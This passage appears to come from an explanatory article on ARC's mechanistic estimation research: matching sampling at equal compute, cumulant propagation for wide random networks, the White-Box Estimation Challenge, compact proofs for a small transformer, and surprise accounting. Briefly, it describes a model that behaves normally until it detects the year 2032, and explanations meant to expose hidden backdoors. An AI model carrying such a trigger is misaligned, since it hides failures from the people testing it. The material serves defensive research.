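The estimate depends heavily on the default. Wu considers a similar program whose outputs are 0 or 1, but starts from an estimate of 1/2 because neither output seems more likely. After 100 ones, the estimate is still almost exactly 1/2, whereas ARC's was almost exactly 0. Wu also suggests that an estimator with no arguments might guess that there are 500 twin prime pairs below 1,000 if it gives every pair a 1/2 chance of being twin primes, or 250 if it gives every number a 1/2 chance of being prime. This is a form of the reference class problem,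 and the presumption of independence doesn't solve it, because the answer depends on which events the estimator starts with.

Michael Winer of ARC gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) in which sampling and mechanistic estimation use almost the same formula. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(6) is +1 and λ(8) is −1. The goal is to estimate the average of λ(i) over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Both methods calculate λ for m of these numbers and add up the results. The sampler divides the sum by m, and the mechanistic estimator divides it by 2³⁰.

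Suppose m is 1,000, and 520 of the values are +1 and 480 are −1. The sum is 40, so the sampler's estimate is 0.04. The mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It starts from zero, on the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated, and each calculated value moves it by 1/2³⁰. If every value is calculated, both methods give the exact answer.

If the values of λ behave like a billion coin tosses, the sampler's typical error is about 0.03 and the mechanistic estimator's is about 0.00003, because the sampler's estimate extends chance variation in its 1,000 values to the rest. If the true average were 0.5, the sampler's estimate would soon be close to it, while the mechanistic estimator's would stay near zero until someone supplied an argument for changing it. Mathematicians have proved that +1 and −1 become equally common in the long run, but Winer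 notes that no one has proved the values behave as if they were independent.

### Why "mechanistic" has no definition

ARC uses "mechanistic" without a formal definition. Wu's informal definition is that deductive reasoning appeals directly to the structure of the quantity in question, which Wu calls "necessarily vague" because nobody has formalised heuristic reasoning. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole, so if two internal units rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they do so on other inputs.

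Whether an estimator uses randomness is only a rough guide to whether it is mechanistic. ARC suggests a similar test, whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but adds that the test isn't entirely correct. An estimator can be inductive without using randomness. For example, a fixed formula can produce inputs that look random, and averaging the network's outputs on them is still induction, as Wu and also Christiano and colleagues point out. Some mechanistic estimates also involve randomness. In the Liouville example, someone can choose the m numbers at random and the estimate is still mechanistic, because it draws no conclusion about the numbers left out.

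People who accept the general idea can still disagree about a particular algorithm. One of Wu's estimators follows the distribution of a network's internal values from layer to layer, and each layer requires some two-variable integrals that have no exact formula. A program could approximate them by random sampling. Wu accepts this because a two-dimensional problem is small enough for samples to cover thoroughly. Winer's rule, taken literally, forbids it, because the program would be using the average of a sample to estimate the average of a whole it hasn't examined. ARC says its researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work, but outsiders have no definition for checking a new estimator.

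## Matching the accuracy of sampling at equal cost

The definition of a heuristic estimator leaves open how much computation to use and how accurate the result should be. In 2025, ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, which links the two. It compares a mechanistic estimator, which never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones, with a sampler that has the same running time. If there is time for N forward passes, the estimator's squared error should be no larger than the sampler's expected squared error, which is the variance divided by N.

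Matching sampling at equal compute ties how specific an estimate should be to the compute budget. With a budget of 100 passes through the network, the estimate should be as accurate as one from 100 random runs, and with 10,000 passes its squared error should be 100 times smaller. The estimator can take more of the network's structure into account as the budget grows, without having to run every input.

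### The principle, term by term

Let M be an architecture, meaning a network's layout without its weights, and let M_θ be the network with weights θ. The advice π is a string that describes the network's structure. The budget is 1/ε² forward passes, which is 100 passes for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

ARC's first version says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G_M, and for every θ there is advice π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

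1. G_M(θ, π, ε) takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² forward passes.
2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − average of M_θ(x))² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ(x), where x is a uniformly random input.
3. G_M is mechanistic.

The estimator is chosen before the weights, so nobody can design it for one particular network. The advice can depend on the weights but not on ε, so the same advice has to work for every budget. Because the first condition allows a "fixed multiple", an estimator that always took 50 times as long as the sampler would still qualify.

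ARC has not proved the principle but gives a reason to believe it. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the gap, since their average has a typical error of 0.005. If the outputs were independent coin tosses, the average over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would typically be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 0.5. A gap of 0.01 is far too large to be chance, so something in the circuit's structure must explain it, and the advice can describe that structure. If the estimator still does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the advice left out some of the structure.

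### Advice that contains the answer

As ARC points out, the first version is flawed because the advice π can simply state the average. If a spam filter flags 10% of messages, π could be the number 0.1, and the estimator could copy it almost instantly and without error. Only the third condition rules this out, and it depends on the term "mechanistic", which has no formal definition.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the same network. It splits the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The advice comes first, then someone picks c at random, and the estimator has to give the average output over x for that c. The second condition becomes

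average over c of (G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of (variance over x of M_θ(c, x)).

If the context is the first 40 bits of a message, there are about 1.1 trillion contexts, each with its own flagging rate, while the small spam filter has only 10,100 weights. The advice can't be much longer than the weights, so it can't list a trillion unrelated rates and has to describe something that holds across contexts. The repair depends on having many contexts, because with a 5-bit context there would be only 32 rates and the advice could list them all.

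ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts. In some architectures the context c could itself be a program that the network runs on x. The advice can't depend on c, so accuracy for every context would mean estimating the average output of any program without advice, which ARC considers "too much to ask for".

In the repaired version, the advice can still include claims that the estimator can't check. Suppose someone generates a vast number of networks whose outputs look random and keeps the one whose average is furthest from 1/2. That average is extreme because of how the network was selected, and it has no structural explanation. ARC allows the advice to include the claim that the network is an extreme case. A stricter version could require the estimator to verify everything it reads, but ARC thinks this would multiply the time the estimator needs by the length of θ, and doubts that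 it would be practical.

### A circuit with 1,024 random outputs

The circuit with an average of 0.49 might depend on only the first 10 of its 100 input bits, and might return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible settings for no particular reason. In ARC's example, the advice is that only 10 bits matter, and it omits the 49% because that figure is an accident. The estimator has to compute the figure by running the circuit on the 1,024 settings, which gives the exact average without trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

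Suppose the budget is only 512 passes. ARC's estimator checks 512 settings and treats the rest as 50/50. ARC says only that the squared errors of the estimator and the sampler would both be on the order of 1/512, with the estimator's somewhat lower. The exact figures are easy to calculate if the 1,024 outputs behave like independent coin tosses.

For the estimator, each unchecked output has an expected squared distance of 1/4 from the guess of 1/2. The errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the average is

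512 × (1/4) / 1,024² = 1/8,192,

a typical error of about 0.011. A sampler draws random 100-bit inputs, so some settings of the first 10 bits come up more than once. Its expected squared error is about

(1/4) / 512 = 1/2,048,

a typical error of about 0.022. The estimator's squared error is a quarter of the sampler's. Half of the advantage comes from not repeating settings, because a sampler who knew about the 10 bits and tried each setting at most once would have a squared error of about 1/4,096. The rest comes from not assuming that the unchecked outputs resemble the checked ones.

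If the estimator checks m settings, the ratio of its squared error to the sampler's is m(1,024 − m)/1,024². The ratio is largest, at 1/4, when m is 512. With no runs, the guess of 1/2 has an expected squared error of 1/4,096, which is lower than the sampler's after 512 runs.

These figures depend on the advice being complete. If some structure missing from the advice made 90% of the outputs 1, the estimator would get about 0.9 for the settings it checked, use 0.5 for the others, and return about 0.7. The sampler would return about 0.9.

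### Three conditions that rarely hold

When the remaining outputs are unexplained randomness, a mechanistic estimator has little to exploit, so ARC asks only that it match sampling. The estimator can gain much more when there is structure. Suppose a program checks a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic, which happens only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and we can tell from the structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

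A sampler would need around 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, or about 32 years at a billion runs a second. ARC says estimating the three conditions separately takes roughly 3 million samples, a million for each.

A million samples per condition is the bare minimum, because a million samples of a one-in-a-million condition contain no instances about 37% of the time. All three estimates would be above zero only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise their product would be zero. With 100 million samples for each condition, the product would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the runs would still take less than a second. If two of the conditions always held together, however, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the product.

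ARC wants estimates like this for training AI models. A developer could search for situations in which a model is likely to cause a catastrophe, while training the model to avoid causing one. Both tasks require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

The matching sampling principle wouldn't guarantee a useful estimate for the valve that opens wrongly on one input in 10²⁰. An estimator that always returned zero would stay within the error limit for any budget below about 10²⁰ passes, but it would miss the fault completely. ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, such as trained networks. This is a hope and doesn't follow from the inequality.

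### Following a distribution through a random network

ARC first met the standard on a geometric problem that needs no advice. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the task is to estimate how often a further random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them, which is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer network outputs only zeros. ARC's algorithm processes the k directions one at a time, updating a polynomial that approximates whether the further direction is within 90 degrees of all those processed so far. A larger compute budget allows a higher-degree polynomial. The same approach works for the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, and a later ARC post groups these problems as expectations of random products.

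Random neural networks are harder. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks like the spam filter. (This is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who wrote *Deduction-Projection Estimators*.) Every layer has n units, where n is called the width. After each hidden layer, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, a common starting point for training, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all its inputs. In the principle's terms, the weights are the context, and there is no advice.

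Their method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

1. Choose the highest order K to track.
2. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
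3. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the means.
4. At each ReLU, replace the function with the polynomial that fits it best for a normal variable with the estimated mean and variance. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants after the ReLU, leaving out the smaller terms.
5. After the last layer, return the means.

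No input passes through the network at any stage.

A small example shows where the error comes from. Let a and b be two independent standard normal inputs, and let one unit compute 3a + 4b. The result is normal with variance 9 + 16 = 25, and its average after the ReLU is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. A second unit computes 4a − 3b, which has the same variance and is independent of the first. A unit in the next layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. The difference has mean 0 and variance about 17, and a normal variable with that mean and variance would average 1.65 after another ReLU.

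The true average is 1.41. The difference isn't normally distributed, because it is exactly zero whenever both earlier units are negative, a quarter of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to about 1.56. In a wide random network, each unit sums hundreds of weakly related numbers, so its distribution is much closer to normal and these corrections are small.

The width also determines which terms the algorithm can leave out. The covariance of two different units is typically around 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A unit's variance does not shrink with n, so Wu and colleagues separately handle terms in which a unit is repeated, using cumulants of its powers, such as its square. When K is odd, they also track a single total from the next order. With these two adjustments, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Making the networks wider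 didn't reduce the error without them.

K controls how specific the estimate is, and a higher K requires more computation. For 256 units, the third-order cumulants form a table of about 16.8 million numbers. For K of 3 or more, the highest-order table has a compact form that is smaller by a factor of about n. Using this form speeds up the algorithm by a similar factor without changing its answers.

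A forward pass takes time proportional to n², so sampling to a squared error of ε² takes time proportional to n²/ε². The basic algorithm takes the same time, as the matching sampling principle requires. With the compact form, the time is proportional to n/ε². The constant factors differ, but if they were equal, the compact form would be 256 times faster than sampling at a width of 256. Wu and colleagues prove these results for a fixed number of layers and for polynomials in place of ReLU, though they expect them to hold for ReLU too. The n/ε² result also requires a fairly strict error target, with ε² shrinking at least as fast as 1/n².

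### Accuracy at width 256

The proofs concern very wide networks, so Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers. They got the true averages from 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, and measured computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, at width 256 with 4 hidden layers, its best algorithms were more accurate than sampling over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed fewer than 1/100 as many FLOPs for the same squared error. The advantage was about a factor of 1,000 with 2 hidden layers, but with 8 layers the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which uses evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

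Despite these comparisons, the current programs often take longer to run than sampling does, because many small operations that add few FLOPs take up most of the running time. The FLOP counts also leave out repeated work that a better program could avoid. Wu and colleagues expect that further programming could solve this, and ARC says it made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

The method did especially well on rare outputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test that returns 1 if a unit's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average is a probability. They gave the third-order algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, a hundredth of 1/5,695, its typical error was less than 30% of the true probability. A sampler using the same amount of computation would usually return zero, and its typical error would be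 about 10 times the true probability. The algorithm outperformed every other method they tried until the probability fell to about 1 in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695 but still far larger than the valve's 1 in 10²⁰.

ARC researchers studied rare outputs in language models in 2024. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes experiments on one- to four-layer transformers, the type of network used in chatbots. He gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling today's inputs might never reveal this failure, which would become common once that year arrived. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases.

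### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth was the clearest weakness. In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms. In its announcement, ARC said that its methods "break down as the depth grows", but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Each contestant submits a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates every unit's average value. The program may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd compares the estimates for the last layer with averages from a very large sample, then multiplies the mean squared error by the share of the budget used. The lowest score wins. The multiplier's minimum is 0.1 in AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* and was 0.5 on an earlier version of the challenge page. Above the minimum, a plain sampler gains nothing by changing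 its number of runs, because halving the runs doubles the squared error and halves the multiplier.

The networks and budgets have changed with each round, as AIcrowd explains in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| Round | Width | Layers | Budget per network (FLOPs) | Layers ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
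| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1/64 |

One forward pass takes about 2 × layers × width² FLOPs, so each of these budgets pays for about 65,000 passes.

Contestants can include data files with their programs, so they could store the answers for the 50 networks used in the public rankings. ARC's first version of the principle has the same flaw, and AIcrowd's solution is similar to ARC's. In Phase 1, AIcrowd also ran every submission on 50 private networks, according to a reply in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. For the final ranking, it will generate networks that no contestant has seen.

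According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance.

A conjecture by Wu and colleagues suggests why this should help. They think the squared error of their algorithm, divided by the variance of a single pass, is at most c(L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. On the same scale, sampling with 65,000 passes gives about 1/65,000. For K = 3, and with c set to 1 because its value is unknown, the formula gives 1/512 in Phase 1, much worse than sampling, and 1/262,144 in Phase 2, about four times better. The real value of c could easily change that result, and AIcrowd still expects the 16-layer depth to be a challenge.

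Contestants have published some scores. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a Phase 1 score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling, for a program that uses a fixed set of well-spread input directions instead of random ones. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) lists a score of about 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Team Puffi, which used a similar set of directions. The team also tracked cumulants through the first nine layers and used the result to correct its samples, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%. Its purely mechanistic program scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times worse than the combined method and 2.6 times worse than plain sampling.

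An earlier edition of the same survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. All these figures come from participants and the public networks. AIcrowd was still evaluating Phase 1 on private networks when it opened Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026. The winners are due to be announced on 15 November.

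The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a suitable estimator exists, so the Phase 1 scores don't disprove it. But they show that ARC's known methods fall well short of it on deep, fairly narrow networks, and that a mechanistic calculation can improve a sampler even when it is too inaccurate to replace the sampler. ARC is still most interested in mechanistic methods, and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. That prize, worth $20,000 in Phase 2, is separate from the prizes for the best scores.

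### Networks that have been trained

In a random network, the low-order cumulants hold most of the important information. Training can change this, because it selects weights for their combined effect. A high-order relationship among many units may then matter more than all the low-order ones, and an algorithm that stops at K = 3 will miss it. In that case the estimator needs advice, which could specify which relationships to track.

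ARC's first attempt at trained weights, in its 2025 post, used a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and only the weights out of it are trained. ARC approximates the network's final sum, before the last activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. It groups the polynomial's coefficients by degree and puts them in the advice. The advice has room for the coefficients the estimator needs as long as the budget is smaller than the width of the hidden layer.

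The estimator then has to combine the coefficients into the cumulants of the final sum. Each cumulant is an infinite series whose terms come from multiplying the tables of coefficients in different patterns. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, there is enough time to approximate the series by brute force. Otherwise the estimator has to identify and skip the patterns that contribute almost nothing. ARC reported substantial progress on this but not a full solution.

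In 2026, Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They adjusted the small network's weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of the average difference between the two, a method they call mechanistic distillation. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because their accuracy guarantees cover only random networks, and the small network stops being random as soon as training begins.

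For larger trained networks, ARC plans something like a proof by induction. The base case is the random network at the start of training, which the 2026 results partly cover. The inductive step would update the advice after each change to the weights, so that the advice reflects the structure that training creates. ARC expects this step to be much harder than the base case.

Wu and colleagues also defend a broader conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the process that produced the network's weights. They call the conjecture "bold" and illustrate it with two chess-playing networks. If it is true, someone could estimate how often one network would beat the other from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy, without having them play any games.

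## Scoring an explanation against brute force

No estimate can be more accurate than brute force, so ranking explanations requires a score other than accuracy. Researchers have proposed two. One compares the length of a proof with how much it guarantees. The other measures, in bits, how much coincidence remains after the explanation.

### Proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer small enough to check on every possible input. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has 8,320 weights and a single attention step, which gives each number a share of the attention and averages the information they carry, weighted by those shares. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs on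 average.

Each proof sets a lower limit on a network's accuracy. It combines a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy with a record of that calculation for one network. The general argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the FLOPs in the calculation. Brute force runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no calculation. The interesting proofs lie in between and depend on knowing how the network works.

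The researchers used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. This network attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number 3 higher than another gets about 41 times as much. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention step that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

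Their "cubic" proof uses a modest part of this knowledge. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input (9, 23, 50, 31), these include (9, 9, 50, 31) and (23, 23, 50, 31), which keep its largest and last numbers. If the network gets all such simplified inputs right, it must get the original right, roughly because attention takes an average, and an average of cases that favour 50 also favours 50. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³, about 262,000, instead of 64⁴. "Sub-cubic" proofs go further: they group cases and check only the worst possibility in each group.

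| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 67.5% | 2²² (4 million) | 2¹² |

The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer FLOPs than brute force, and its result is less than five percentage points lower. The last column measures ignorance by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers, while the cubic proof leaves 16,384.

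Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They conclude that short proofs require understanding and also provide it. For example, one part of the network carries information from the last number to the output, bypassing attention. Replacing that part with its average barely changed the guaranteed accuracy, which shows that its effect hardly depends on the last number. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they think this is because they don't fully understand how the network copies.

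### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

A proof must allow for the worst case of everything it doesn't calculate. Suppose the right answer wins whenever the sum of two contributions, A and B, is positive. If the last number is large, A is 10 and B is between −9.5 and −8.5. If the last number is small, A is −10 and B is between 10.5 and 11.5. The sum is always at least 0.5, so the right answer always wins. But a proof that saves time by finding the lowest value of each contribution separately adds an A of −10 to a B of −9.5, even though these values never occur together. The total is −19.5, so the proof can't guarantee that the right answer wins.

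Gross and colleagues partly solved this problem by splitting B into its average for each kind of last number and a small remainder. Adding the averages to A gives 1 in both cases, and the remainder is never below −0.5, so the proof gives the correct minimum of 0.5. In the transformer, this raised the accuracy guaranteed by a sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, for about the same number of FLOPs.

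Small errors are harder to handle in a proof when there are many of them. Suppose a simplification introduces 100 unrelated errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Their sum is typically about 0.1 in size, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a sum of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, it is almost certainly safe, yet the proof fails. In the transformer, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and the product is very simple, with one pattern about 620 times stronger than the next. But when the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guaranteed accuracy was useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

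The looseness of a bound is still informative. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention was close to the single pattern the proof assumed. So someone could use the guaranteed accuracy to grade an interpretation of a network, at least in examples as small as this one.

ARC supported this project, but it doubts that proofs can work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an image-recognition network in which one curve detector feeds another in a later layer. A proof that the later detector responds to curves would have to rule out a third unit that cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume no such unit exists until they find one. ARC wants to make that habit precise by estimating the effect of unexplained parts instead of assuming the worst about them.

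Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) does this for a transformer of the same design that reads ten different numbers. There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many for brute force. Wu's estimator divides the possible values of each internal quantity into ten equally likely bands and records only the average of each band. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, works out the result for all 100 pairs of averages, and sorts the results into ten new bands. The estimate takes about 3 seconds.

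For a well-trained network, the estimator gave 0.99992 for the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and the measured value was 0.99990. Wu then made 100 worse networks by adding random noise to the weights, and on those the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. These estimates are much closer to the truth than the proofs' lower limits, but the true value can be lower than the estimate, so guaranteed accuracy can't serve as a score for them.

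### A circuit that always returns TRUE

ARC's alternative score is called surprise accounting. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event is worth 10. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An explanation's score is the sum of two terms, and a lower score is better. The first term is the number of things that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon still is given the explanation.

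ARC illustrates the score with a circuit that has 8 input bits. In the top half, the bits go through four gates, then two, then one, and each gate is either AND or OR. The bottom half has the same layout and uses the same bits. NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE, sit on some of the wires in both halves. A final gate combines the two halves. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit returns TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

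| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 × log₂(1/0.5) = 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 1 + 15 = 16 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 16 + 7 = 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each output, so 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row. If the final gate is OR, it returns FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, so the probability of TRUE rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise by almost 150 bits.

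The NOT gates in the two halves are related. In each of the 8 pairs of wires that carry the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other 7 pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts had a 50% chance of being true, so specifying them all takes 15 bits.

Suppose one of the first gates in the top half has inputs a and b. The corresponding gate in the bottom half then receives their opposites. If nobody has noticed a pattern in the AND and OR gates, each gate is equally likely to be either. The two gates both return TRUE only if both are OR, which has probability 1/4, and a differs from b, which has probability 1/2. The probability that both return TRUE is therefore 1/8, rather than the 1/4 expected of unrelated gates, so their correlation is −0.5. The correlation halves at each later layer, to −0.25 and then −0.125. At the final gate, the probability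 that both halves return FALSE falls from 1/4 to 1/4 − 1/32 = 7/32, so the probability of TRUE is 25/32, or 0.78125.

The NOT pattern saves only slightly more than the 15 bits it takes. A search that kept only large improvements would have discarded it, but the last step depends on it. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. By De Morgan's laws, the opposite of "a AND b" is "NOT a OR NOT b", so the bottom half always returns the opposite of the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE. The 7 pairs of gates take 7 more bits, and no surprise remains.

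In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but an explanation can score well without being one. The explanation based only on the final OR proves nothing about the circuit, yet it scores far better than no explanation. If the circuit had computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are designed to look random, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating them as random.

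### When a lookup table is good enough

Surprise accounting offers a reply to the argument for always running the program. Suppose someone explains the circuit by listing its output for each input. The list leaves nothing unexplained, but each entry could have been the other value, so the list itself contains 256 bits of surprise. Brute force moves all the surprise from the second term to the first without reducing the total. Similarly, a slip of paper with the answer on it adds as many bits of surprise as it removes.

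The gap grows quickly with the size of the circuit. A version with 128 inputs would have 255 pairs of wires, 127 pairs of gates and a final OR, so the same explanation would take 383 bits. A complete list of outputs would take 2¹²⁸ bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Nobody could check all those outputs to confirm that the circuit always returns TRUE, but a random sample gives us something to explain. If the circuit returns TRUE on 1,000 random inputs, the surprise is 1,000 bits with no explanation, about 416 after noticing the final OR, and 383 with the full symmetry. So the symmetry already explains the sample best, and it also covers every input nobody has run.

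ARC applies the score to networks that memorise facts. A lookup table is an acceptable explanation of such a network's answers only if no other explanation has a lower total. Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally common. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits. If the questions were about coin tosses recorded in the training data, probably no explanation has a lower total than the table. If a simple rule gives the right answer to 900 of them, the remaining surprise is about 469 bits, and the rule plus a list of exceptions has a lower total than the table as long as the rule takes much less than 500 bits.

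An explanation of a single output has little room to improve on brute force. If a spam filter flags 10% of messages, a flag on one particular message carries log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of information. To beat a forward pass, an explanation would have to rely on less than 3.3 bits of coincidence about the filter, and few interesting explanations could. Discovering that five bits of a message are enough to trigger a flag would improve the score only if it accounted for many messages at once. The singleton class is therefore usually good enough for one message, but a table of all 2¹⁰⁰ messages is a very poor explanation of the filter's average.

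### When to stop looking

A low score doesn't rule out a lower one. ARC's test compares the score, which is the total surprise, with the amount of optimisation, or selection, that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no particular reason to expect a better explanation. If the score is much higher, the explanation probably leaves out some structure.

The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and made the bottom half by copying it and negating the copy. This fixed 7 gates and 14 places for NOT gates in the bottom half. The designer also made the final gate an OR and left its two inputs alike, for a total of 23 fixed choices. About one in 8.4 million random circuits with the same layout would have all 23 features. The best explanation above also uses 23 bits, so by this test the search can stop.

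A slightly shorter explanation is possible. In a small circuit, one gate takes a and b, another takes their negations, and a final OR combines the results. The circuit returns TRUE on every input unless the first two gates are both AND, so three of their four combinations work. The same holds for each of the 7 pairs in the larger circuit, where the one harmful combination is two ANDs or two ORs, depending on the NOT gates further along. An explanation only has to rule out the harmful combination, which takes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, for each pair instead of 1, bringing the total to about 18.9 bits.

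ARC allowed for this by saying that its construction might be redundant in some way. But the example shows that the test can be hard to apply. The designer made 23 bits of choices to produce a result that needed fewer, since someone who kept generating random circuits until one always returned TRUE would have used less optimisation. It is even harder to say how much of the selection during a network's training was necessary for a particular behaviour.

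ARC hopes to automate the search for an explanation. A general explanation would have adjustable parts, such as whether each pair of wires is the same or different, and a training procedure would adjust them to reduce the total surprise. ARC expects that the explanation will have to be trained alongside the network, so that it can account for how training shaped the network, including any hidden backdoors. ARC could then use the explanation to check whether the network has some desired property.

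### Encodings and shortest descriptions

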